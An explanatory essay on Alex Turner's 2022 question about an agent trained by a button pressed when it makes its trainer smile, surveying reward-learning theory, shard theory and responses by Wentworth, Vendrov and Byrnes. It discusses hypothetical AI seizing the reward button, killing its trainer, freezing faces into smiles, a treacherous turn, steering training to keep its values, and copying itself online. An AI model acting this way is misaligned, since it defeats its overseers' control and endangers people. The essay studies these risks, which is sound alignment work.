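# Alex Turner's question "what goes wrong with 'reward the agent when it makes you smile'?"

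## What does the exercise ask, and which familiar answers does it question?

In August 2022, Alex Turner asked readers of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked sites for discussing the risks of advanced AI, what goes wrong with "reward the agent when it makes you smile". Turner, who writes online as TurnTrout, is a researcher in alignment, the study of how to build AI systems that pursue what people want them to pursue. Turner described a simple training scheme, in which a person presses a button whenever an AI makes them smile, and asked what the AI would end up caring about. The field already had well-known answers, most of which predicted disaster. Turner doubted them and wanted a causal account of how this training would lead to its outcome.

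### Training by reward

Reinforcement learning means training a system by scoring what it does. The system, called the agent, uses a rule called its policy to choose actions based on its observations. In modern systems the policy is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Reward is a number assigned after the agent acts, which a training algorithm uses to decide how to change the parameters.

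In the family of algorithms called policy gradients, the basic rule is short:

new parameters = old parameters + step size × reward × (the direction that makes the chosen action more likely)

A simple example is an agent with one parameter, θ, that tells a joke with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ) and otherwise keeps quiet. At θ = 0, the probability of a joke is 50%. Suppose the agent tells a joke and gets a reward of 1. With a step size of 1, the rule adds 0.5 to θ, which raises the probability of a joke to about 62%. A second rewarded joke raises it to about 71%, while a joke that earns no reward leaves θ unchanged. The arithmetic alone does not show whether an agent that has gone through many such updates comes to *want* reward.

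Real tasks add the problem of credit assignment. If a smile comes after a hundred actions, the agent has to work out which of them led to it. The Engines of Our Ingenuity, a radio series from the University of Houston, describes Richard Sutton's approach in a 1984 dissertation. The learner keeps predicting how much reward is still to come and learns from changes in that prediction, without waiting for the final outcome.

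Most large networks are also pretrained before they receive any reward. In self-supervised pretraining, the network learns to predict missing or upcoming parts of its data, so nobody has to label anything. Reinforcement learning then starts from a network that already contains a lot of knowledge.

### The smile set-up

Turner's agent begins as a huge pretrained network of this sort, trained on several kinds of data, such as text and images. It therefore has some concept of people, jokes and smiles before anyone first presses the button. The reward only has to change how the agent uses those concepts, so the pretraining data is part of the problem. The network also has a recurrent state, a memory that it carries from one step to the next. Without this memory, information would pass through the layers only once for each action. Recurrence lets the network continue a computation across many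 actions, which makes extended planning easier to imagine.

The agent has a body and acts both in the real world and in simulations. A chatbot could make someone smile only through words, but this agent could also fall over, bring a present, touch a face or walk up to a button, so the physical disasters that people worry about are at least possible. Simulation allows much more practice than real time would, though Turner doesn't specify how the trainer's smiles would enter there. The learning algorithm also gives exploration bonuses, which are extra reward for trying unfamiliar things. These push the agent towards actions it would otherwise never try, so the button is not the only thing shaping it.

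The trainer watches through a webcam that the agent does not know about at first, so early rewards cannot reinforce a plan to make the trainer smile. They can reinforce only what the agent was doing in its own surroundings, such as telling a joke to somebody nearby. By the time the agent discovers the webcam, it already has habits, and these will influence what it does with that knowledge.

Turner calls the button an "antecedent-computation-reinforcer" because pressing it strengthens the computations that came before the press. Several events come between the agent's action and the parameter update. The camera records the action, the trainer finds it funny and smiles, a finger presses the button, and a number reaches the training algorithm. In ordinary training these events occur together, so each is a reward correlate, meaning something that regularly accompanies reward. The joke that starts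 the chain is one too. The record of rewards does not determine which of these correlates, if any, the agent will come to care about.

Finally, Turner suggests a curriculum of population-based self-play, in which many agents train against one another, so their opponents improve as they do. Turner stipulates that this continues until the agents are generally intelligent, which rules out the answer that training would stall at a few slapstick routines. The exercise asks what the agents would use that intelligence for.

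Parts of this idea have already been proposed. Slashdot's *Microsoft Proposes AI That Improves When You Smile* reported on a framework that rewards an exploring agent using a model's prediction of how people would smile at the agent's progress.

### The button story and the frozen-smile story

Turner names two standard replies. In the button story, once the agent is smart enough, it kills its trainer and presses the reward button forever. In the frozen-smile story, it paralyses the trainer's face into a smile. People tell these stories together, but they are competing claims about what the agent wants. The agent in the button story cares only about presses, so it has no use for smiles once it controls the button. If it cared about its trainer's smile, it would have a reason to keep the trainer alive.

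Both are much older than the post. Bill Hibbard, then at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, seriously proposed something close to the smile set-up in *Super-intelligent Machines*, a 2001 column for the journal *Computer Graphics*. He distrusted fixed rules like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics because he thought a clever enough machine would look for loopholes, so he preferred to work on what reinforces the machine. Simple machines would learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values, so that human happiness reinforced the machines' behaviour and unhappiness discouraged it. Hibbard also warned that a machine built to maximise average happiness might learn to cause the deaths of unhappy people.

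Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to work full-time on the dangers of advanced AI, objected on a mailing list in May 2003. Yudkowsky wrote that a euphoric drug would satisfy such a machine, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". Hibbard replied on 30 May 2003 that an intelligent learner does not stay with its first simple signal. Hibbard's example was a baby, who starts out attached to warmth, milk and smiles, and whose simple values become connected to a rich set of values about its mother as its mind develops. This claim about how reinforcement turns into values during learning comes closer to Turner's question than most of what followed.

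A year later, Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), an essay on what a safe AI should aim at, included early versions of both stock stories side by side. In the first, an AI built around a reward button that people press when the AI pleases them might fill the solar system with ever-larger representations of total reward. In the second, an AI trained on "making humans smile" might acquire a goal that tiny smiley faces satisfy, and fill the solar system with those.

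Yudkowsky then used the smiley faces to criticise Hibbard's column by name in a 2006 draft of a book chapter. Hibbard objected in an email of 5 June 2006 that a superintelligence would recognise human expressions better than people do and "will certainly not be fooled". In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) argued that Yudkowsky's example was contradictory because it assumed a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human one.

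In their exchange of 15 June 2006, Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence could tell a human smile from a molecular one, but questioned whether it would *classify* them as people hope, with the human smile as positive and the molecular one as negative. Hibbard accepted this as a better wording of the problem but rejected the conclusion. He argued that people broadly agree on what counts as a human, and that a machine reinforced for agreeing with them would learn to classify as they do.

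Yudkowsky set out the full argument two years later in *Magical Categories* (2008), which quotes Hibbard's objection and tries to refute it. Suppose the training examples contain three smiles, marked positive, and an assortment of frowns, cats, boats and cars, marked negative. The machine is later shown a molecular smiley face. One rule counts it as a smile and another does not, yet both fit every training example. The number of such rules is enormous, since there are 2^65,536 possible black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels, and 2 raised to *that* number of ways to sort them into positive and negative. Which rule the machine learns depends on how it generalises, and more intelligence does not make it favour the rule its makers intended. On this view, reinforcement for human agreement has the same problem, because the machine must also learn what counts as agreement.

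The essay then grants, for argument's sake, that Hibbard's machine has a perfect concept of a smile, and reaches an outcome much like the frozen-smile story. While weak, the machine could produce smiles only by pleasing its programmers. Once it had its own nanotechnology, it would tear off a person's face, fix it in a permanent smile and "start xeroxing". This failure differs from the molecular smileys because the machine has the right concept but finds a horrible way to satisfy it. Hibbard (2012), in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, later conceded a related mistake, that the AI would modify humans to make them easier to satisfy, and declared the smiley-face argument moot.

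The version that Turner's readers would have known best comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom used the term "perverse instantiation" for an AI that fulfils its goal in a way its programmers never intended. In one example, the final goal is "Make us smile" and the perverse instantiation is "Paralyze human facial musculatures into constant beaming smiles". The book also describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and strikes once it is strong. For instance, an AI with the goal of making its sponsor happy gives helpful answers and earns money until it works out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would make the sponsor happy more reliably.

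In these examples, Bostrom stipulates a goal and asks how a superintelligence would carry it out. That is a sensible question, but nobody in the smile set-up installs a goal. There is a network, a person with a button, and a rule for changing parameters. The frozen-smile story applies only if this process would leave the agent with one dominant goal, and that goal would be smiles. The button story depends on a different assumption, that a reinforcement learner's reward signal is in effect its final goal. Steve Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, attributes this view to Bostrom. If it is right, the button story follows fairly quickly, but Turner thinks it is wrong because of how training works.

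Retellings have tended to hide these additions. Hibbard's column at least included a training process. Bostrom's example starts from a finished goal, and in Popular Science's later *How To Create Super-Intelligent Machines That Won’t Kill Us*, somebody simply asks an AI to make a person smile and it targets the facial nerves. Turner's post includes the training process again.

### Did anyone believe these stories?

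One commenter on the post thought that Turner had picked a weak opponent, and doubted that anyone would actually claim the agent would care about literally making you smile. The commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky's molecular smiley faces were already a much stranger generalisation, and that Yudkowsky would expect the real goal to be stranger still, too strange to describe in a four-word phrase. Turner replied that the story seemed representative of risks that people write about, declined to look for quotations, and added that the post was not mainly about who had said what.

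Another commenter admitted to having often repeated this scenario and the related one about an AI that turns everything into paperclips. The commenter said they were meant to show that nobody knows how to rule such outcomes out, not to forecast them, so something equally bad and harder to foresee might happen. On this view, the field eventually needs an argument that rules such outcomes out, at least probabilistically and under stated assumptions.

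The written record mostly supports these commenters on the history. Yudkowsky wrote in his 2004 examples that an AI "may" do these things, and Bostrom's smile example illustrates a stipulated goal. Neither is a prediction about a network trained with a button. *Magical Categories* is more categorical, but it too starts from a goal that engineers have built in. But if the story shows only that we cannot rule out an outcome, it gives no reason to think that outcome likelier than many others. Anyone who presents it as the default result of rewarding smiles needs a further argument, and Turner's complaint still applies to them. The second commenter's demand also seems close to Turner's own, since an argument that ruled out the frozen smile would have to address the details of training.

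### What an answer has to contain

Suppose the agent tells a joke near a person, trips over a cable, and the trainer laughs and presses the button. Several computations were running in the seconds before. One may have detected a person nearby and called up a joke, another may have been selecting actions to hold the person's attention, and a third was controlling the agent's balance poorly. A good answer has to cover which of these the update strengthens and by how much. It also has to account for the order of events, because an agent that learns about the webcam after ten thousand rewarded jokes is in a different position from one that learns about it on the first day. Finally, it has to cover how the result generalises when the agent can do things it never did in training, which is where Yudkowsky's point that many rules fit the same examples applies. The familiar stories start at this last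 stage and assume what happened in the earlier ones.

Turner guessed that the agent would end up with a collection of influences tied to particular situations, with no single overriding wish for smiles or for reward. Respondents disagreed, some sharply. But Turner was openly unsure, expected that something would probably go wrong, and did not offer the scheme as a way to align anything. Turner posed the question because researchers were designing very complicated systems of reward and feedback when, as far as Turner could tell, nobody could say what this relatively simple one would do. The underlying question was "How do reinforcement schedules map into inner values?", and using a more elaborate scheme does not answer it.

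That seems a fair reason to start here, though the reward rule is the only simple part of the setup. Two people can give different answers because they have pictured different versions of the network, the unspecified future algorithm or the self-play curriculum.

Some readers valued the post's approach as much as its content. One was happy and relieved to see someone who knew the standard arguments and took them seriously question the orthodox answer, which others might avoid for fear of looking silly. Another called the post a good exercise in deliberate questioning. One commenter recalled how frustrating earlier debates had been, from 2010 to 2014, when the people who objected to the basic arguments about AI had clearly not understood them.

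## Why does Turner expect neither a reward-seeker nor a smile-maximiser?

Turner's case against the button story comes from the essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), posted shortly before the exercise. Turner had once shared the assumption behind that story, even while writing a PhD on reinforcement learning theory. The essay argues that reward shapes an agent, and that the agent will probably end up caring mainly about something other than reward.

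To make the claim testable, Turner defines a "reward optimizer" with an example. You eat pizza with friends after work, and the taste releases reward in your brain. Offered either the reward without the pizza or the pizza without the reward, a reward optimizer reliably takes the reward. Earning a lot of reward is not enough to qualify, since a keen pizza eater does that too. Because the definition is about choices, an agent could meet it without representing reward explicitly anywhere in its network. Turner concedes in a footnote that most people would probably take the pleasure without the pizza, which makes the example a little awkward, but doubts that pleasure and reward are the same thing in the brain.

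### What reward does in the update

The policy gradient rule from the previous section looks like this in symbols:

change in θ = α × R × ∇θ log πθ(a | s)

θ stands for the network's parameters, α for the step size and R for the reward. πθ(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s, and the last term is the direction to move the parameters to make that action more likely. R appears only as a multiplier, so a larger reward makes the step longer and a negative one reverses it. The direction otherwise depends on the network and the action it took. In this basic version, the network never receives R as an input.

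Suppose an agent keeps one score for telling a joke and another for silence, and its probability of joking is e^(joke score) divided by the sum of e^(joke score) and e^(silence score). Both scores start at 0, so each action has a probability of 0.50. The agent tells a joke and gets a reward of 1, with a step size of 1. The rule adds 0.5 to the joke score and takes 0.5 from the silence score, and the probability of a joke rises to 1/(1 + e^−1), or about 0.73. (The one-parameter agent in the earlier example reached only 0.62 because it had no second score to lower.)

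Now suppose the agent has a third action, pressing the reward button, with a probability of 1%, and the rest is split evenly between joking and silence. If the agent tells a joke and earns a reward of 1, the probability of a press falls to about 0.9%. The update uses only the reward that followed the action taken, so it never reinforces an action the agent hasn't tried, however large the reward would have been.

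The same arithmetic shows that this protection is fragile. If the agent had pressed the button by accident and received a reward of 1, the probability of another press would have risen from 1% to about 4%. A reward of 10 would have raised it above 99%. Turner advises keeping the button away from the agent until it can predict what pressing would do to it. In the smile set-up, the trainer keeps the button somewhere else, so this condition is met at first.

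However, one commenter on the essay pointed out that actions in a large network share parameters, so reinforcing one action can also make a similar, untried one more likely. For example, an agent rewarded for pressing doorbells might become more likely to press other buttons.

### From updates to motives

The formula describes changes in probabilities, and Turner needs several more steps to reach a conclusion about what the agent wants.

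Turner's first reason is that the update strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward, and few of those are about reward. When you enjoy the pizza, your brain has to work out which thoughts led to it, and these might include "the pizza shop is nearby" or the routine for getting out your wallet. Somebody who bought the pizza because "this pizza is going to be so rewarding" would have that thought strengthened, and could gradually become a reward optimizer. Turner therefore accepts that there is a path to reward-seeking, but on this account the most direct one starts with an agent that already makes decisions for the sake of reward.

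Why wouldn't an agent start out that way? Turner answered with another question. If the agent works in a blue room, why wouldn't it start out acting for the sake of blue walls? Both accompany success, and the update alone does not favour either. (Turner later withdrew this reply for pretrained language models.)

Theorems guarantee that some reinforcement learning algorithms find the policy with the most reward, but only under conditions that real agents don't meet. Value iteration, one such algorithm, keeps a table with an estimated value for every state of the world and repeatedly passes high values back to the states that lead there. If taking cocaine on another continent were rewarding enough, the agent would eventually travel there to take it. But a real robot that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, so a sensible robot leaves most actions untried. Turner agrees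 that AIXI, a theoretical agent defined as a reward maximiser, would kill its operators and seize the reward channel, but knows of no reason to think that real trained networks approach AIXI as they improve.

Finally, by the time an agent can plan to take the button, it already has other motives, and it can predict that pressing the button would train it to press again. An agent that cares about telling jokes would reject the plan because it would expect to tell fewer jokes. Turner thinks this is also why most people don't wirehead, meaning stimulate their own reward system directly. They care about things like their dogs, and they expect that wireheading would make them stop caring.

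Turner's conclusion is milder than the essay's title. Turner expects intelligent agents to care somewhat about reward, as a secondary value. A note dated 18 September 2023 also restricts the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, in which the agent does not use a separate model of the world to predict the results of its actions. Examples are REINFORCE, which is the plain rule above, and PPO, a popular variant that limits how far each update moves the policy.

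This limit matters because the exercise specifies only "some awesome future RL algorithm". Turner also writes in the essay that starting from a pretrained language model changes the agent's initial computations, and that he had not tried to analyse how. The smile agent starts from a pretrained network, so the essay's argument covers a simpler agent than the one in the exercise.

Turner also corrected the essay in November 2022. The original version described reward as reinforcing earlier computations, as does the exercise's name for the button. Turner decided this was not true in general, since updates can also create new computations. The revised essay describes reward as making certain actions more likely in certain situations.

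### Shard theory

The points above concern what the agent probably won't want. To predict what it will want, Turner relied on shard theory, which was still being developed. Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022) had begun a series of posts, *Shard Theory*, that July. An overview by David Udell (2022), also called *Shard Theory*, came out on 11 August, the same day as the exercise. It presented the theory as a research programme on how reinforcement schedules relate to the values that agents learn. Quintin Pope and Turner published the main statement, "The shard theory of human values", on 4 September.

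A shard is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in situations like those in which it was reinforced. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the research centre where Turner was then a postdoc, uses a smile as its example. Your friend's smile triggers reward in your brain. Your brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward, such as deciding to see the friend or tell a joke, and these grow into a shard that is active around friends. An important difference from Turner's exercise is that his agent doesn't at first know that anyone is watching, whereas you see your friend smile.

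The theory relies heavily on evidence from people, because they are the only general intelligences whose values we can study as they form. One critic of the reward essay thought this evidence was weak because human brains contain a lot besides reinforcement learning. The critic doubted that reinforcement learning could explain the details of people's fear of death or their hopes for their children. Turner's side replied that learning to predict the world also shapes which concepts people's desires attach to. That makes the theory more plausible, but it also makes an agent's values harder to predict from its rewards alone.

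In the smile set-up, the first shards would form around whatever the agent was doing when the trainer smiled. Turner's example is "if near a person, then tell a joke". Turner expects updates to build on concepts that the network already has, so pretraining helps these shards form. Someone who already runs from wolves can easily learn to run from all large furry animals after a bear frightens them. Similarly, a few rewards could connect the agent's concepts of people and jokes. If the trainer also laughs when the agent falls over, a separate shard might form around falling over near people.

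On Turner's account, when the agent later learns about the webcam and the button, this first changes what it predicts and doesn't have to change what it wants. People can know that their brains have a reward system without caring mainly about it. Similarly, the joke shard gives the agent no reason to seek a button press that doesn't lead to a joke.

Turner's argument removes reward as the agent's motive for wanting the button, but the agent may still fight the trainer for it. Pope remarks in a footnote to *Reward is not the optimization target* that an AI would probably want to control the button, if only to stop training from changing its values in ways it wouldn't endorse. Pope classes this as seeking power rather than reward, though the trainer might not notice the difference.

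Eventually the agent can also think about its own shards. In October 2022, Turner illustrated this stage with an imagined AI that earns reward for approaching diamonds. Its shards sometimes conflict, so it might stop to look at a nearby diamond and miss the chance to acquire a hundred others. Once it understands this, it changes itself so that its strongest shards all do better, in something like a negotiated settlement. One of those shards seeks power, because power was useful in many training tasks. The AI kills everyone along the way, which Turner allowed because the story was only about whether it would go on making diamonds. A smile-trained agent might reach a similar settlement among shards that value jokes, company, power and, more weakly, reward, but the theory doesn't imply that this settlement would be safe.

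*Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* replies to Turner's diamond story. It objects that such an AI might acquire many related goals, such as glittering things or being close to diamonds, and that Turner's account of reflection amounts to little more than the AI noticing that it has shards. Turner agreed that the right shard might fail to form, but thought that fairly simple interventions could plausibly fix this. The objection about related goals is stronger for smiles, because Turner's diamond trainer deliberately swaps in other objects so that only diamonds earn reward, and nobody in the smile set-up does anything similar. Shard theory describes how the agent might settle its values, but does not predict which values it would end up with.

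### Turner's answer

Turner's answer to the exercise was "I don't know precisely what goes wrong, but probably something does". Turner also suspected that one could write plausible causal stories in which things end up "bad but not horrible". Turner thought it very probable that influences like the shards above would steer the agent towards things that had correlated with reward in the past, with no single value determining its behaviour.

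Turner put a number on only one claim, with 80% credence. It says that it is very hard to train an agent which, after reflecting on its motives, settles into maximising expected utility over nothing except the quantities that people usually propose. Maximising expected utility means giving each outcome a number U and choosing the action with the highest average, weighted by probability:

expected utility of an action = sum over outcomes of P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

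The usual proposals for U include the number of diamonds, the number of happy people and the reward signal. Turner contrasts these with odd quantities, such as how often the agent has to look at a cube in a blue room, or how much risk of death it thinks it has faced, measured in micromorts (one-in-a-million chances of dying).

The word "only" is important in this claim. Suppose the agent ends up maximising the number of jokes it tells minus twice the micromorts it runs up. It has a definite utility function and could be dangerous, yet it fits Turner's claim because that function includes an odd term. So the 80% is not a probability that things go well, or that the agent has no overall goal. The claim is also about how hard it would be to produce a pure reward-seeker or smile-maximiser on purpose. If that is very hard, neither is likely to arise by accident, as the stock stories suppose.

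### Would a reward optimizer score better?

Perhaps the most serious objection to the reward essay comes from a commenter, who argues that once a system understands the world well, choosing whatever it expects to bring reward should work better than trying to do the task. Training favours what works better, so over time it should produce reward-seeking policies. In the smile set-up, the trainer may prefer puns, forget to press when tired, or smile at a text message and press anyway. An agent that thinks about when presses happen can exploit these quirks, unlike one that just tries to be funny.

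Turner replied that selecting for something does not guarantee an agent that wants it. Evolution selected humans for spreading their genes, for example, but humans mostly aim at other things. Selecting for reward also selects for everything that reliably goes with reward. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching red objects just as strongly. Turner also said that a better score may be a reason why something *should* happen, but does not explain the chain of events that would lead to it.

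The commenter was not persuaded. People do have a fairly strong desire for thriving grandchildren, and more selection would probably make it stronger. The reply about red objects works only if the reward and the task match almost perfectly. When a person gives the rewards, an agent can nearly always get slightly more reward by thinking about that person.

Suppose that on each attempt the agent asks either "what is funny here?", which earns 0.60 on average, or "what will get a press?", which earns 0.65. Let p be the probability that it asks the second question, set by a single parameter. With a step size of 1, the average update to that parameter is p × (1 − p) × 0.05. If p starts at 10%, it reaches 50% after roughly 270 average updates. If it starts at 0.1%, that takes about 20,000, and if it starts at zero, it never rises. Real training is noisier, and an early habit could become entrenched.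 But the commenter is right that training steadily pushes the agent towards the better-scoring way of thinking, though the push depends, as Turner says, on how often the agent already thinks that way.

This seems to me to weaken Turner's position on the smile set-up. A pretrained network may well start above zero, the trainer's presses are an imperfect guide to anything else, and training continues until the agents are generally intelligent. Turner also concedes that a broad curriculum could help produce a reward-seeker, since thinking about reward is useful in every task while telling jokes is useful in only a few. The people who answered the exercise disagreed about a separate argument, that training also favours compact policies.

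Turner's remaining defence is that a clever agent can choose its own experiences. Suppose an agent trained to seek raspberries, each worth a reward of 1, encounters a maze with a blueberry worth 100 at the end. If the agent foresees that eating the blueberry would turn it into a blueberry-seeker, it can stay out of the maze, and the training algorithm never gets the experience needed to change the agent. Another commenter found this bizarre, arguing that an agent that can predict how a reward would change it can surely predict the reward too. The commenter expected EfficientZero, an algorithm that plans with a learned model, to go straight for the blueberry.

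### Agents that plan

That reply leads to agents outside the scope of Turner's 2023 note. In *Reward button alignment* (2025), Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies the safety of AI designed like the brain, considers an agent with a model of the world and a value function, which is a learned estimate of how good each situation is. It imagines the results of different plans and picks the one that its value function rates highest. After each experience it updates the value function, in simplified form, like this:

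new value = old value + α × (reward + value of what comes next − old value)

Suppose this agent watches someone press the reward button and immediately gets a reward of 1. With α = 0.5 and nothing of value afterwards, the value it assigns to seeing a press rises from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and then 0.875 over three presses. Any plan that ends with a press now looks very attractive to the agent, and it can work out how to get there without millions of repetitions. Byrnes compares this to tasting one delicious restaurant meal, then booking a table and finding the right bus to go back.

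Strictly speaking, this agent wants the button pressed, not reward, just as a hungry person wants food, not reward. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, an earlier essay by Byrnes, argues that agents which plan ahead generally don't try to maximise their reward signal. This gives Turner some support. But the practical result is close to the button story, and the post calls the whole approach "a terrible plan". Byrnes expects such an agent to seize the button if it can, and probably to wipe out most or all of humanity so that nobody could interfere.

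The result depends on conditions that the smile set-up only partly meets. The agent must already understand the world fairly well, which pretraining could provide. It must also see the button being pressed and experience a few of the resulting rewards, which Byrnes calls "hits". Knowing about the reward isn't enough, just as hearing about a drug doesn't make anyone an addict. Other sources of motivation must be much weaker or switched off. Turner's agent can't see the trainer at first, also gets exploration bonuses, and has a history of being rewarded for jokes before it learns about the button.

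If the button stays hidden, Byrnes expects the good feeling to attach to the act itself, so that sending a good email would be satisfying like eating when hungry. This is much like Turner's account of jokes. In the discussion under the post, Byrnes agreed that Turner's argument was correct for its own setting and said their views differed partly because they had different kinds of algorithm in mind. Byrnes still thinks hiding the button would end badly, because the agent would learn to value *seeming* to do the task and would try to copy itself onto the internet to gain power.

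For an agent that plans, a lot depends on what happens after it discovers the trainer. Turner argues that it would avoid the reward button as a sensible person avoids heroin. But in the smile set-up, the trainer presses the button. Once the agent can watch, every successful joke lets it see the trainer press the button and then immediately brings reward, whether or not the agent wanted that experience. To avoid it, the agent would have to look away or stop being funny.

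## What did the respondents predict, and where did they disagree?

Few respondents defended the button story or the frozen-smile story as usually told. The longest argument was about whether the agent's motives would be as scattered as Turner expected.

### Would training produce a planner with a few simple goals?

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who posts as johnswentworth, thought that Turner had left out compression. Wentworth argued that training selects not only for high reward but also for compact policies, which need few parameters to implement. Suppose a toy network has ten parameters, each set to 0 or 1. If a policy needs particular values for four of them, the other six are free, so 2^6 = 64 settings implement it. Only four settings implement a policy that needs eight particular values. If both policies earn the same reward, a random pick among all these settings is 16 times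 as likely to give the compact one. Real training doesn't pick at random, but Wentworth expected it to favor compact policies too.

Wentworth argued that a planner with a short list of goals is more compact than a long list of habits, because it can work out the right behaviour when it needs it and the network doesn't have to store every case. This argument came from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a paper on how training might produce systems that are optimizers themselves. The goals could be smiles, button presses, or anything equally compact that correlated almost perfectly with reward in training. Wentworth guessed that human values come from something like tens of simple proxies, and that machine learning would probably produce fewer. On this view we can "probably rule out" Turner's spread of influences.

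One early respondent agreed, but only for agents trained on very many tasks. An agent trained only on smiles would gain little from general planning, so Turner's answer would be more likely in that case. But Turner's curriculum is supposed to produce general intelligence, so the smile set-up is closer to the many-task case than it sounds.

Turner took Wentworth to mean that the network would search in every situation for plans that optimise one fixed objective, and thought this would work badly. Suppose the agent chooses among 20 actions at each of 10 steps. That makes about 10 trillion possible plans, and checking a million of them a second would take almost four months. Storing the results of earlier thinking and reusing them takes much less computation, and Turner identified these stored results with shards. Turner also objected that humans are generally intelligent but do not search in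 every situation to optimise a simple objective.

Another respondent accepted that the agent would plan, but thought that compression applied to goals as well. A network could store one compact rule that produces a goal to suit each situation. The agent might aim at puns over dinner, pratfalls with children and silence at a funeral, without storing each goal separately. It would still be close to what Turner described.

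Somebody objected that this was only a matter of words, since a person who wants to win does different things in chess and in football, but we can still call winning the goal. The first respondent answered that a generator of goals is a different kind of thing from a goal, just as a language model is not a collection of sentences. They ended up mostly agreeing about the facts. The difference could still matter in new situations, because an agent with one underlying goal can carry it into any setting, while a generator might produce a goal nobody has seen before.

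One respondent described a less comforting compact policy, in which a superintelligence with messy values works out that it is in training. It learns what earns reward without coming to want it, and steers the training process so that its values survive. The trainer could infer very little about those values from its high score.

Wentworth then restated the argument without the word "search". He argued that the agent needs general problem-solving because its training tasks vary, and because solving one problem usually means solving several smaller ones. Compactness makes it likely that the network has only a few routines for this, perhaps just one. Such a routine works for any goal. It may use stored solutions and rules of thumb, and it doesn't have to list and compare whole plans.

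Turner replied that this was roughly what "contextually activated computations" had meant all along, so the two disagreed less than it had first seemed. If one planner can serve any goal, we could find a planner in the smile agent and still not know whether it serves a single desire for smiles or many shards.

### The argument over gradient descent

Ivan Vendrov challenged the compactness argument more directly in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022). Gradient descent, the standard way of training networks, repeatedly adjusts the parameters in the direction that improves the score. Vendrov agreed that it favours simple models in some sense, but doubted that this was the sense Wentworth needed.

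One measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given behaviour, however long that program takes to run. Vendrov's extreme example is bogosort, which sorts a list by shuffling it until it is in order. The program is very short, but it needs about 3.6 million shuffles on average to sort ten different items.

A network has a fixed amount of computation and memory for each action. Vendrov imagined one limited to 50 sequential steps and 100 kilobytes of working memory. Any computation it used to compare plans could not also be used to improve its direct response. Vendrov therefore thought that training might well produce "a diffuse bundle of heuristics".

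In the discussion, Vendrov added that gradient descent favours networks with a low norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared parameters. A network with a lower norm may use more parameters. For example, a network with parameters 3 and 0 uses only one of them and has a norm of 3, while a network with parameters 2 and 2 uses both and has a norm of about 2.8.

Vendrov's post also limits the claim to search in a narrow sense, where a process evaluates many candidates and returns the best. A thermostat pursues a target temperature without considering any alternatives, and training might still produce sophisticated versions of that. Vendrov allows that training might produce search in randomised mazes, where there are few shortcuts to learn, or if future methods favour models with short descriptions, much as evolution had to fit the instructions for a brain into a genome. So even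 if Vendrov is right, the smile agent could still pursue goals in dangerous ways.

Wentworth responded on 15 August 2022, four days after Turner's post, with *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*. It defines general-purpose search as any process that takes any of a wide range of problems and returns a plan. People plan a trip to the shops by finding a free hour in the calendar, then picking a shop near wherever they will be, and remembering that the frozen food has to go home straight afterwards. They don't imagine thousands of complete trips and discard the bad ones.

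This works because there are general ways to find good shortcuts. One is to ignore most of the constraints, solve the easier problem, and use the answer as a guide. In a maze, you can pretend the walls aren't there and first try the directions that lead towards the exit. Such shortcuts usually depend more on the surroundings than on the goal. For example, someone with little free time should check their calendar first, whether they are planning a holiday or a dentist's appointment. A smile-trained agent that had learned how people and rooms work could therefore reuse most of its planning skill for a quite different goal.

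In the comments on Wentworth's post, Vendrov conceded that general methods for finding shortcuts were a strong reason to expect something like search, and that the habit of breaking problems into smaller ones was an even stronger reason, though only in recurrent networks. The second concession applies to Turner's agent, which has a recurrent state. Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, added that agents in the real world keep meeting situations for which they can't have memorised a response.

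Vendrov still rejected the compactness argument. If most parameters in a large network were free to vary, Vendrov wrote, it should be possible to shrink a model like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but in practice the limit was about 2 before performance fell dramatically. Lucius Bushnaq replied that half of the directions being free would already be a lot, and that a free direction may involve many parameters at once, so it can't simply be deleted. Bushnaq also had some mathematics suggesting that low norm and short description might be related after all. Vendrov said that this would change the argument if it was correct.

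If we assume an agent is generally intelligent, Wentworth seems right that it will have some general way of planning. The stronger claim, that compactness rules out many different motives, depends on an unsettled theory of what gradient descent tends to produce, and a general planner can work with many motives.

### Proxies along the causal chain

Another respondent mostly agreed with Turner and used a model from *Convergence Towards World-Models* to explain how the agent would come to value things other than reward. The model represents the world as a network of causes. The agent controls some points in this network, observes others, and gets its reward from a point that may be many steps away. The further away the reward point is, the more the agent must know about everything in between to control that point well.

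But the agent begins forming rules of behaviour at once, before it understands the whole chain, and these rules can only aim at things it already knows about. In the smile set-up, it might learn to aim at laughter in the room long before it knows there is a trainer. That proxy could capture perhaps more than 90% of the available reward.

The respondent predicted that "friction" could keep the agent using the proxy even after it discovers the button. A rule with a long record of success gains weight, which makes the agent less likely to replace it with an untested one. A new rule can still displace it if it works 10 times as well, but not if it works only 1.1 times as well.

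We can picture each rule as building up credit according to how often the agent uses it and how much reward it brings. Say the agent uses an old rule 90% of the time, for a reward of 1, and tries a new rule 10% of the time. The old rule gains an average of 0.9 per attempt. If the new rule earns 10, it gains an average of 1.0 and pulls ahead, but if it earns 1.1, it gains only 0.11 and falls further behind.

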